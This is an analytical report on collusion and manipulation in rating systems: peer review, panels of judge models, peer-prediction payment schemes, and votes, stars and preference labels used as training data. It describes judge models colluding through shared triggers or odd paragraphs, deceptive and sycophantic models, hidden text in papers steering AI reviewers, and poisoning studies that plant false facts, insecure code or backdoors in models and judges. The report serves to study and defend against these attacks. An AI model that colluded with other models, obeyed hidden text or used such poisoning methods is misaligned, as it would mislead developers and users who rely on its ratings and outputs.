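One solution is to split the participants at random into groups and count only votes from other groups. To choose ten winners from two groups, the organisers take the five participants in each group with the most votes from the other. Participants compete only within their own group and vote only on the other, so their votes cannot change who wins in their own group.

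The rule can choose less popular winners because it discards votes within a group. With two groups, the winners have on average at least a quarter of the votes that the most popular set of the same size would have. This worst-case guarantee approaches 100% as the number of winners grows, if the number of groups grows with it. The split must be random, because if everyone knew it in advance, or the organisers always used the same one, all the votes might fall within groups and the winners would be arbitrary. Alon and colleagues proved that no rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total if it must choose a set number of winners and prevent participants' votes from affecting their own chances.

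Two colluders in different groups can still help each other. If X is in the first group and Y is in the second, X's vote raises Y's chances in the second group, and Y's vote raises X's chances in the first. A random split separates a pair about half of the time with two groups and 90% of the time with ten, so adding groups preserves more dishonest votes as well as more honest ones.

No better rule can fix this. Suppose nobody has voted yet, and the two participants least likely to win, X and Y, then vote for each other. A rule that prevents pairs from both gaining by trading votes must leave at least one of them, say X, no more likely to win than before. If X then withdraws the vote for Y, X's chances must stay the same, because participants' own votes cannot affect their chances of winning. X is now the only participant with any votes, but the rule still gives X roughly the same chance as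 a lottery would.

Alon and colleagues show that no rule that resists colluding pairs can guarantee a noticeably better result than a lottery does. If a conference accepts 200 of 1,000 papers by lottery, the accepted papers have, on average, at least a fifth of the votes that the 200 most popular papers have. A collusion-resistant rule might still do much better on ordinary votes.

### Detecting rings from their bids

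The defences so far limit what a ring can gain but don't identify its members. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether organisers could find the members from their bids. No public data set has real colluders labelled, so they added artificial rings to two sets of bids that they assumed to be honest. One set had real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers, and the other had synthetic bids on 2,446 papers.

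The algorithms looked for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often. Two of the algorithms had previously caught fake accounts or reviews on other websites. The researchers scored each group an algorithm found by its overlap with the ring, which is the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. If an algorithm flags ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

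When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm achieved an average overlap above 31%. The algorithms did much better on larger rings. On the real bidding data, some reliably found rings of 20 or more whose members had made at least 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. On the synthetic data, they succeeded only with more extreme rings.

Undetected rings could still get members assigned to review each other's papers. On the real bids, they got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers, and 54% of members had at least one paper reviewed by another member. On the synthetic bids, the figures were 24% and 35%.

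The study does not give a false-alarm rate, but it counts honest groups that look like rings. The synthetic data contained honest groups of four reviewers who had bid on all of each other's papers. It also contained many honest groups of 12 with at least 90% of the possible links, where a link means that one reviewer bid on at least one paper by another. Researchers in a small field naturally want to read each other's work. A conference that investigated every such group would mostly investigate innocent people, and an accusation can ruin a career even if it is later withdrawn.

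The artificial rings consisted of randomly chosen authors. Real colluders probably work in the same field, which would make their bids look more natural and improve their chances of getting each other's papers. But the algorithms used only bids and authorship, while investigators could also look for past collaboration or bids on papers far from a reviewer's expertise. Jecmen and colleagues recommend developing methods that use such information, and investigating a suspected ring thoroughly by hand before taking any action against it.

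### Combining several defences

Prost's November 2026 proposal for peer-to-peer publishing assumes that any single defence can be evaded. Its system, MagMell, would rank papers after publication, without a committee to assign reviewers. It would make new identities harder to create, start trust from changing sets of seed members, and give more weight to endorsements from outside an author's own research community. Reviewers would stake some of their reputation on each assessment, then gain or lose it once slower evidence, such as citations, came in.

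The system would also limit how much any person can review. At a typical reading speed of 238 words per minute, a 7,000-word paper takes about 29 minutes to read. A review submitted five minutes after the reviewer first opened the paper would look suspicious, although the reviewer may have skimmed it.

MagMell would combine its signals by taking the lowest one. If an author scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on three signals and a ring raises the first two by 0.3 each, the average rises from 0.47 to 0.67, but the minimum stays at 0.3. Prost proves, in a simplified model, that an author can then gain at most the difference between their highest and lowest honest scores by cheating, here 0.3. This holds only if no mixture of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs. The designer therefore needs signals that are hard to fake together, but can't easily know in advance whether a ring will find a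 way to fake them all.

In simulations, fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. The ranking of honest accounts also came to reflect their quality less closely, probably because one weak signal can pull down a good author. Prost also found that the system could rarely settle whether a criticism was justified, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. MagMell exists only as a specification.

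### Assigning judge models to outputs

The operator of a panel of judge models can skip bidding, since there is no need to match models with answers they would prefer to grade. This removes the easiest way for colluders to get assigned their partners' answers. Random assignment does less to protect the average score, however. Suppose three judges, drawn at random from a model's 11 rivals, grade each of its answers, and one rival always adds three points for a partner. That rival is on the panel 3/11 of the time and raises the panel's average by one point when it is, for an average gain of 0.27. The average gain would be the same if all 11 rivals graded every answer. Randomness matters most for a single decision, such as whether to accept a conference paper. Over thousands of answers, luck evens out and the colluders' share of the pool determines their gain.

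A small pool also limits how low the cap q can be. If each answer needs three of 11 judges, q must be at least 3/11, or 27%, because the judges' probabilities of being assigned to that answer have to add up to three.

Bans on review loops, such as two reviewers judging each other's work, are similarly hard to apply to AI models that rate each other. In PeerRank, each of the 12 models is judged by the other 11. If only one model in each pair could judge the other, each model would have 5.5 judges on average. Alternating the direction from one question to the next would let all 11 judge each model over time, but two models could then return each other's favorable ratings, as authors can do across conferences. A ban on loops of any length would leave at least one model with no competitor to judge it, so the operator would need an outside judge.

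Splitting the models into groups looks more promising if each developer's models stay together. Models from the same developer would then never judge each other, which would remove family preference along with self-promotion. But the rule picks winners within each group and does not produce a single ranking. Two developers in different groups could also still agree to favor each other's models.

Collusion may be easier to detect among models than among people. A conference reviewer reads only a few papers, whereas each PeerRank judge grades 420 answers from every rival. An operator could use these grades to check whether one judge rates a particular rival far higher than the other judges do. It would still be hard to tell whether a high rating came from collusion or shared taste.

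AI systems already seem to write some of the papers and reviews at conferences meant for people. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated, and that another conference found hundreds of apparently invented citations in its papers. If three reviewers give a paper to the same model, the authors get one model's judgement three times, however carefully the organisers chose the reviewers. The model may also rate a paper higher if it helped write it.

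For its 2026 conference, ICML allowed some reviewers limited use of AI and prohibited it for others. The organisers hid text in the papers telling any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. According to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, they flagged 800 reviews by people who were not supposed to use AI, checked each one by hand and rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The post predicts that reviewers will look for hidden text before using a model next time. Authors could also hide text asking for a favourable review, which would give them some of the benefits of a colluding reviewer without the reviewer's consent.

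## Peer prediction: paying raters for agreeing with each other

Annotators who label AI outputs often earn a fixed sum per item, so one who guesses quickly makes more per hour than one who reads carefully. An operator who already had the correct labels could pay for accuracy, but would have little need for annotators. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a judge model, because they have to reward some verdicts over others without knowing which are right.

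Peer prediction scores each rater against another rater instead of against a correct label. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Their method pays raters according to how well their reports predict the report of a randomly chosen peer. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, honest reporting is then an equilibrium if all raters start with the same beliefs about the items, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. What a rater sees must also be related to what the peer sees. The paper describes a plan to elicit honest grades that did not meet this condition because it scored each grader against a number unrelated to anything the grader had observed.

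### Agreeing without effort

Suppose two annotators each judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct, and half of them are. An annotator who reads an answer carefully is right 80% of the time, and the two make errors independently. If both read carefully and report honestly, they are both right on 64% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so they agree 68% of the time.

The simplest payment rule gives each annotator 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. If both work honestly, each earns 0.68 per item on average. An annotator who switches to always answering "yes" while the other stays honest earns only 0.50, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always answer "yes", each earns 1 without reading anything. This is also an equilibrium, because an annotator who returned to honest work while the other didn't would earn only 0.50.

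This agreement is uninformative, because the two would give the same answers whatever the items contained. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that every peer-prediction scheme has uninformative equilibria, since raters whose peers ignore the items have no reason to look at them either. In three of the studies they cite, people reported truthfully, but in a fourth they colluded on uninformative answers. Paying for plain agreement also rewards anyone who can see the other reports first, such as the Bittensor validators who copy the consensus.

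### Subtracting expected agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, try to pay only for agreement that comes from looking at the items. Their rule for yes/no questions is

reward = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items.

The second term compares one annotator's answers with the partner's answers to other items. It estimates how often the two would agree if they ignored the items they were rating. The table shows the average reward when both annotators follow the same strategy.

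| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Read carefully and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always answer "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each item | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Answer "yes" if the chatbot's answer is long | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

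The last row assumes that half of the chatbot's answers are long and that length has nothing to do with correctness. The annotators' ratings always match on the same item but match only half of the time on different items. Honest annotators would have to be right every time to earn as much. Even if the annotators judged length by eye and agreed on only 90% of items, they would still earn 0.40. An annotator who works honestly while the partner goes by length earns 0, so once rating by length has spread, no annotator gains by being the only one to stop.

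Honest annotators earn less when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the chatbot's answers are correct, two honest annotators still agree on 68% of items, but their answers to different items would match 61.5% of the time, so their reward, the difference between the two rates, falls to 0.065. The operator can multiply all rewards to make up for this, but that also raises the reward for following a shared cue.

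*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that a scheme's incentive properties alone do not show that it suits a particular application. Luck is one practical problem. If all partners are honest and the operator uses one pair of different items to calculate each reward, an annotator who tosses a coin will out-earn an honest one about 18% of the time over 20 items and about 3% of the time over 100.

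### What the theorems promise

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium if every annotator does better than chance and the operator spreads partners and items evenly. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. This second result assumes that annotators cannot tell items apart before working on them, and that those who make no effort learn nothing. Both assumptions fail when annotators can see an answer's length at a glance.

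They also show that always answering "yes" stops being an equilibrium if annotators have any chance, however small, of being paired with a trusted annotator, who always reports honestly. The rewards must be large enough to cover the annotators' effort, but the operator doesn't need to know who the trusted annotators are.

It is much harder to stop raters from using a shared cue, such as length. Suppose a rater's partner is a trusted annotator with probability e and otherwise judges by length. Honest work then earns the rater 0.18e, and judging by length earns 0.50(1 − e). Even if honest work took no effort, it would pay better only when trusted annotators made up more than 74% of partners.

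Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude collusion by assuming that annotators do not know who their partners are. But annotators can agree without knowing their partners if they all rate outputs by length. A tip on an online forum could spread this shortcut to all of them, and some might find it on their own.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Under its payment rule, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and honest reporting pays strictly more than any strategy that skips examining the items. Other strategies that include examining them may pay just as much. A second version of the rule estimates the statistics it needs from reports on many items, which makes the guarantee approximate. Gao and colleagues object that guarantees like these depend on each rater having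 only one thing to observe about an item.

### Checking some items against trusted labels

Gao and colleagues take the example of students who grade each other's essays. A careful grade takes effort, but anyone can see an essay's length, formatting and obvious grammatical errors at a glance. The researchers prove that no payment scheme can guarantee that honest reporting is always the best-paid equilibrium if the scheme uses only the reports and has no advance information about the pattern honest reports would form. Such a scheme pays the same for a given pattern of grades whether the students read the essays carefully or only glanced at them. Because careful reading takes more effort, every such scheme has cases in which all the students would be better off glancing.

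One alternative is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted grade on essays in the sample and a constant amount on the rest. Each student's best choice then no longer depends on what the others do.

In the annotator example, suppose careful reading costs 3 cents' worth of effort per item, and the operator fines annotators $1 for each wrong label that a check reveals. Honest annotators are wrong on 20% of items, and those who go by length are wrong on 50%. Honest work therefore saves an average of 30 cents on each checked item. If the operator checks a share p of all items, honesty pays when

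p × 30 cents > 3 cents,

so the operator has to check more than 10% of items. If the trusted labels are themselves only 90% accurate, the saving shrinks to 24 cents and the required share rises to 12.5%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. If the operator can only withhold a payment of 10 cents for a wrong label, honest work saves an annotator 3 cents per checked item, and would only break even if the operator checked every item. Honest annotators also lose money to large fines, an average of 2 cents per item when the operator checks 10% of items. The job would have to pay at least 5 cents per item to cover their effort and fines.

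Adding peer prediction doesn't necessarily reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the operator pays 20 cents times the Dasgupta–Ghosh reward on unchecked items. Honest pairs then earn 3.6 cents per item, just over the cost of their effort, but pairs who go by length earn 10 cents. The operator now has to check about 26% of items before annotators do better all working honestly than all going by length. Even then, an annotator whose partners all go by length would do better to join them. To remove that incentive, the operator has to check 32.5% of items, so that the fines outweigh the bonus for matching the partners' answers.

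Gao and colleagues prove that combining peer prediction with checks never needs fewer checks than using checks alone, for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the raters' reports. These schemes include the rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. The proof requires a cue that takes no effort to observe and divides the items evenly among the possible answers, which is easy to find when items have names or descriptions. It also ignores the total amount paid, which is reasonable for course marks but less so for wages.

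Dasgupta and Ghosh had taken the opposite view three years earlier. They thought random checks would be very wasteful at the scale needed, and that an operator could verify too few items to motivate effort. Their view would be right with a fine of 10 cents but probably wrong with a fine of $1. Peer prediction also does better if annotators start out honest, since the 20-cent bonus would then keep them honest without any checks. The comparison by Gao and colleagues matters most when raters are likely to discover a shortcut.

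In 2015, De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a compromise that arranges students in layers. Trusted grades motivate the top layer, and peer prediction motivates the layers below it. In their model, honest grading is the only equilibrium, but Gao and colleagues note that students have to know which layer they are in. Gao and colleagues also report that a system using only checks worked well for three years in a large class, though they designed it themselves.

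### When annotators use the same chatbot

A chatbot can serve as a shared cue. If two annotators paste in verdicts from the same chatbot and get the same replies, they agree on every item. As long as half the verdicts are "yes", each annotator earns 0.50, however often the chatbot is wrong. Paid annotators have at least as much reason to do this as the conference reviewers who used AI against ICML's rules.

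Checks are also less effective against a chatbot than against a cue like length. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, honest work saves only 10 cents per checked item, and the operator has to check more than 30% of items instead of 10%. If it is right 80% of the time, as often as a careful annotator, no amount of checking makes honest work worthwhile. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a free cue that reveals quality perfectly, and add that an operator would not need the extra effort in that case.

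Peer prediction is useful to an operator who collects two labels per item, because the second label adds little unless its errors are independent of the first's. Two careful annotators who agree are right 94% of the time, while two who paste from the same chatbot always agree and are right only 80% of the time. The second pair's accuracy on checked items would look normal, so the operator would have to notice that both got the same items wrong.

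### Scoring models by how well their answers predict others

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. To score model A, the expert estimates the probability of B's answer twice, once on its own and once after reading A's answer. A's score is

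log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If reading A's answer doubles the expert's estimate, A earns log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues reason that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will write, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about a sixtieth the size of the model it helped train. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. It also worked better than using Mistral 7B, which is much larger than SmolLM-135M, as an ordinary judge.

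The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it is given, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

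Larger experts can do much worse than smaller ones. In one comparison, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average score and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still benefits from some correct labels.

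Their theorems do not cover collusion. They also assume that each model has one private answer to report, so the objection about shared cues applies here too. The experiment closest to collusion used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with one, two or three prompted to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

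This experiment varied the number of deceptive models but not how closely they coordinated. A collusion ring could agree to end every answer with the same odd paragraph. An expert that had read one member's answer would then predict the others much more accurately, which would raise the ring's scores whatever else the answers contained.

### Peer elicitation games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use peer prediction to reward the judges instead. Three judge models with about 7 billion parameters each decide whether another model's answers are correct, in batches of eight. The scheme splits each batch into two halves. For each half and each pair of judges, it counts how often both said "correct", how often both said "incorrect", and how often they disagreed in each direction. It then calculates

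(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (first kind of disagreement × second kind).

A pair's reward is the product of the results for the two halves, and each judge receives the sum of its pairs' rewards. A judge that always says "correct" earns nothing, because both results are then zero.

In the two-annotator example, honest annotators both say "yes" on 0.34 of items, both say "no" on 0.34, and disagree in each direction on 0.16. With these shares in place of counts, the formula gives 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both annotators go by length, a cue they share, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reward multiplies two such results, so going by length pays 7.7 times as much as honesty, compared with 2.8 times under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule.

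Chen and colleagues adjusted the judges' verdicts over ten rounds to increase these rewards, without retraining the models. The accuracy of the majority vote rose to 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA they were 22.5% and 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

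The weaker judges improved most. On ARC-Challenge, one judge's accuracy rose from 57% to 86%, while the strongest judge's rose only from 83% to 85%. The judges may have combined what each of them knew, or the weaker ones may have learned to follow the strongest. Following a good judge raises accuracy, but it leaves the panel with fewer independent opinions.

Chen and colleagues say their design discourages collusion, but they did not test it with judges that collude. Their proof that the design rewards honesty assumes the judges' reports are independent once the truth is known, but studies of panels have found that judge models often make the same mistakes. Their proof that the judges settle on honest reporting also assumes they start close to it, so it does not cover judges that already share a shortcut.

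A sample batch in the paper shows what can go wrong. Before the adjustment, the majority vote was right on five of eight answers, and it rejected a wrong answer about Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Afterwards, two of the three judges approved all eight answers, including the wrong one about Europa. The majority was now right on six of eight, the same score a judge would get by always saying "correct".

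## Upvotes, stars and preference labels as training data

A false vote on a leaderboard misleads the leaderboard's readers, but if developers also use that vote as training data, it can change what a model writes for all its users. Arena's AutoEval and the proposed AI writers for Community Notes both learn from past ratings. Developers have also long used votes to decide which web pages and code to train models on, and they adjust a model's behaviour afterwards with ratings from users, paid annotators and judge models.

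### Karma and stars as filters

In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. Karma is roughly a post's upvotes minus its downvotes, so the rule used Reddit's readers as unpaid raters of web pages. A post starts with its author's own upvote, so upvotes from only two other accounts could get a linked page into the training set.

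For code, the nearest equivalent is the star, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects (called repositories) that they like or want to find again. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) name the Pile, a large public training set, among earlier efforts that treated stars as a sign of quality. They tested the idea by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript code. One model learned from all 268 GB, and another only from repositories with at least five stars, a filter that removed about 69% of the data.

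With 100 attempts at each programming problem, the star-filtered model's share of problems solved was 3 to 6 percentage points lower. In a test of restoring a missing line of code, exact matches fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

The smaller dataset could explain some of this. Both models were trained on the same total amount of text, so the files in the filtered dataset were repeated about three times as often. Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the two models diverged early in training, when repetition should have mattered least, and conclude that the starred code was also of lower quality for training. This is reasonable, but training a model on a random 31% of the files would have tested it directly. Some filters based on the code itself did better. Removing near-duplicates and files with too few or too many comments brought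 small gains on most of the programming problems, and the final SantaCoder model was trained on data filtered both ways.

### Fake stars

GitHub stars are also for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes merchants who sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, and exchange groups whose members star each other's repositories. The team built a detector called StarScout to find fake stars and ran it on 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

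StarScout flags throwaway accounts that star one repository and do almost nothing else, if the repository has at least 50 of them. It also looks for accounts that act in lockstep. A match requires at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, where at least 25 of the accounts starred each repository within 30 days. Facebook has used the same lockstep algorithm to find fake likes.

The detector flagged 6.0 million stars. Some went to popular repositories that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts seem to star well-known projects as camouflage. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where fake stars exceeded 10% of the all-time total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and outnumbered real stars. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars.

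StarScout found 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts in a known malware campaign. Because they could not measure how often it wrongly flags genuine stars, He and colleagues checked how many of the remaining flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample, and 57% of the accounts, compared with 3.5%. This is good evidence that most of the repositories were involved in some kind of abuse, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake, because GitHub may have deleted many of the repositories for malware or piracy.

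In July 2024, the peak month, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Most campaigns probably matter little for training data, because a dataset collected months later would miss most of the repositories involved. About 84% of those repositories were active for less than ten days, and many seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software or game cheats. Among the surviving repositories that the researchers classified, AI projects were the largest category after spam and malware.

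Fake stars can also do only limited damage to a filter. If someone buys enough stars to get a repository past the threshold, the training set gains code that it would have included without the filter. The harm would be greater if developers gave extra weight to code with more stars. StarScout would be little help against someone who only wanted to pass SantaCoder's threshold, because five bought stars are far too few to put a repository on StarScout's final list.

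Neither study shows that fake endorsements produce a worse model. The study by He and colleagues did not involve training any models, and Ben Allal and colleagues did not separate fake stars from real ones. Fake stars surged only in 2024, after the SantaCoder experiments, so the poor result in those experiments probably reflects genuine stars more than fake ones. The direct evidence that false endorsements can change a model comes from experiments on feedback.

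### How a model learns from labels

A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers fit these scores to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model. An answer's strength is e^r, so

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable, and labels that contradict the current prediction cause larger adjustments. In the example, a label for B causes an adjustment about 2.7 times as large as a label for A does (0.73/0.27).

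On a leaderboard, a false vote changes one competitor's score and indirectly affects others. A reward model calculates scores from the text of answers, so a false label also changes the scores of similar answers. If a hundred false labels favour answers with a certain phrase, the model gives higher scores to answers containing that phrase, whoever wrote them.

Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the formula above to the language model itself and scores an answer based on how much more likely training has made it. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs of answers and can learn from a single upvote or downvote, which suits the thumbs-up button in a chatbot.

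### Planting content with upvotes

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied how false feedback could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model drop its safety training. Later work on poisoned preference labels typically assumed an attacker who controls both the prompts and the answers. Ordinary users cannot write a chatbot's answers, so *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined what a user could do with only prompts and votes.

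The attacker's prompt makes the model produce the false content at random. In one test, the prompt tells the model to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and if tails, that a wag is not a recognised species. The attacker upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one. The model has to give the false reply sometimes so that the attacker can upvote it, but if it did so every time, training would have little left to change.

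Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback instead of attacking a live service. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about wags over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompt. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% figure suggests that the model had stopped favouring the true statement more than it had learned the false one. Its score on a general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%.

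The attack worked better with fake financial news. The model chose false headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500, 81% of the time, up from 34%. It still chose them 73% of the time when the attacker supplied only 100 examples alongside 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the data.

The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model did not learn the planted facts and news, even when 40% of the examples were false. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers, but nobody could supply half of a large chatbot's feedback without attracting attention.

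Insecure code was the exception. The attacker upvoted scripts that skip a standard check of a website's identity, and 200 such examples were enough to make the trained model skip the check in 60% of its own solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. The code result is the most worrying one because an unsafe setting is easy to overlook in a script that works.

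The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the model chose the planted content in 11% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They used GPT-5 only to check that the coin-flip prompt works on a stronger model, and GPT-5 produced the planted reply 43% of the time. They did not test whether false votes could change GPT-5.

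Hillel and colleagues' most important finding may be that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of false examples and much less on their share of the data. On Arena, the number of tactical votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, because honest votes on a model offset false ones. In training data, ordinary feedback about recipes or emails is unrelated to wags, so adding more of it does not cancel the attacker's votes. This pattern may not hold for a large chatbot, which collects far more than 10,000 ratings, but the paper cites 2025 work by Souly and others that found the same pattern in other kinds of data poisoning.

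A commercial provider might well catch this attack, since hundreds of coin-flip prompts about the same imaginary animal would look odd. Honest votes can also cause problems, and a fraud filter would not catch them. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic (too eager to please) as a warning about learning from user feedback.

### When the judge is related to the training data

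Developers often use models in place of human writers and annotators. A large model writes answers, a smaller "student" model is trained on them, and a judge model grades the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on answers from the judge itself or a related model.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three original models judged the trained models against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

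If one student were simply better, it should win more often whichever model judges, so the leakage score compares each student's win rates under the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its win rate with its own judge is then 20% higher than its 50% average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in the pair.

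Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. If the two students were equally good, 23.6% would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. Between Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. But between GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1% and 1.7%, so there was almost no leakage. Perhaps those two models have such similar preferences that neither student gains from being judged by its own teacher.

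The table shows how leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

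The second row shows that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model with little loss. Leakage grew steadily with the share of training data from the related model, and the researchers found no safe level.

Labels leaked much less than answers did. When the large models only labelled which of two answers they preferred, and the students learned from those labels by DPO, the score was 5.2%. This comparison changes both the training method and the data, so either or both could explain the difference. But a developer who wants to use a model's judgment without copying its style has some reason to ask it for labels rather than answers.

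The judges favour their own students' answers but do not seem to recognise them. Given pairs of answers, GPT-4o identified its student's answer 52% of the time, which is about chance, and the other two judges did worse. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in detectable ways. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

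This is a shared bias that involves no agreement, much like family preference on panels of judge models. It is harder to guard against because the favoured student can come from an unrelated developer. A rule against judges grading their own family would still let GPT-4o grade a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

The effect on real leaderboards is less certain. Li, Sun and colleagues compared the rankings from AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, and Arena, where people vote. AlpacaEval placed three Vicuna models, which the researchers count as students of GPT-4, an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena did. Three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

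### Judges with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also bias a judge on purpose. In *BadJudge* (ICLR 2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues inserted a trigger into a judge's training examples and gave those examples the top score. The attacker's model then included the trigger in all its answers. The scheme resembles the secret word in EigenBench, except that the judge's owner is not involved.

The judge was a version of Mistral 7B that graded answers from 1 to 5. The trigger was either the meaningless string "cf", a writing style or a sentence structure, and it appeared in 10% of the training examples. The table shows what percentage of the attacker's answers to 80 test questions received the top score. Before the poisoning, the figures were between 0% and 14%.

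| What the attacker controls | "cf" | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts and labels | 25 | 85 | 10 |
| Texts, labels and which examples to poison | 94 | 63 | 88 |

Someone who posts web pages hoping a developer will collect them controls only the texts, while a dishonest annotator controls both the texts and the labels. The bottom row requires someone who controls the whole dataset, such as an insider or a person who trains a judge and offers it for download.

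The paper claims that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to corrupt a judge. In that test, the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81% of answers got the top score, but the attacker had the full control described in the bottom row. Tong and colleagues suggest that an attacker would need only 900 of 90,000 Chatbot Arena votes to corrupt a judge trained on them. Visitors to Arena do not have that kind of control, and the paper's own results count against the estimate. When the judge compared pairs of answers, as Arena's voters do, poisoning by a dishonest annotator did not help the attacker, whose model won 27.5% of the time with a clean judge and 25% with the poisoned one. Full control raised its win rate from 22.5% to 95%.

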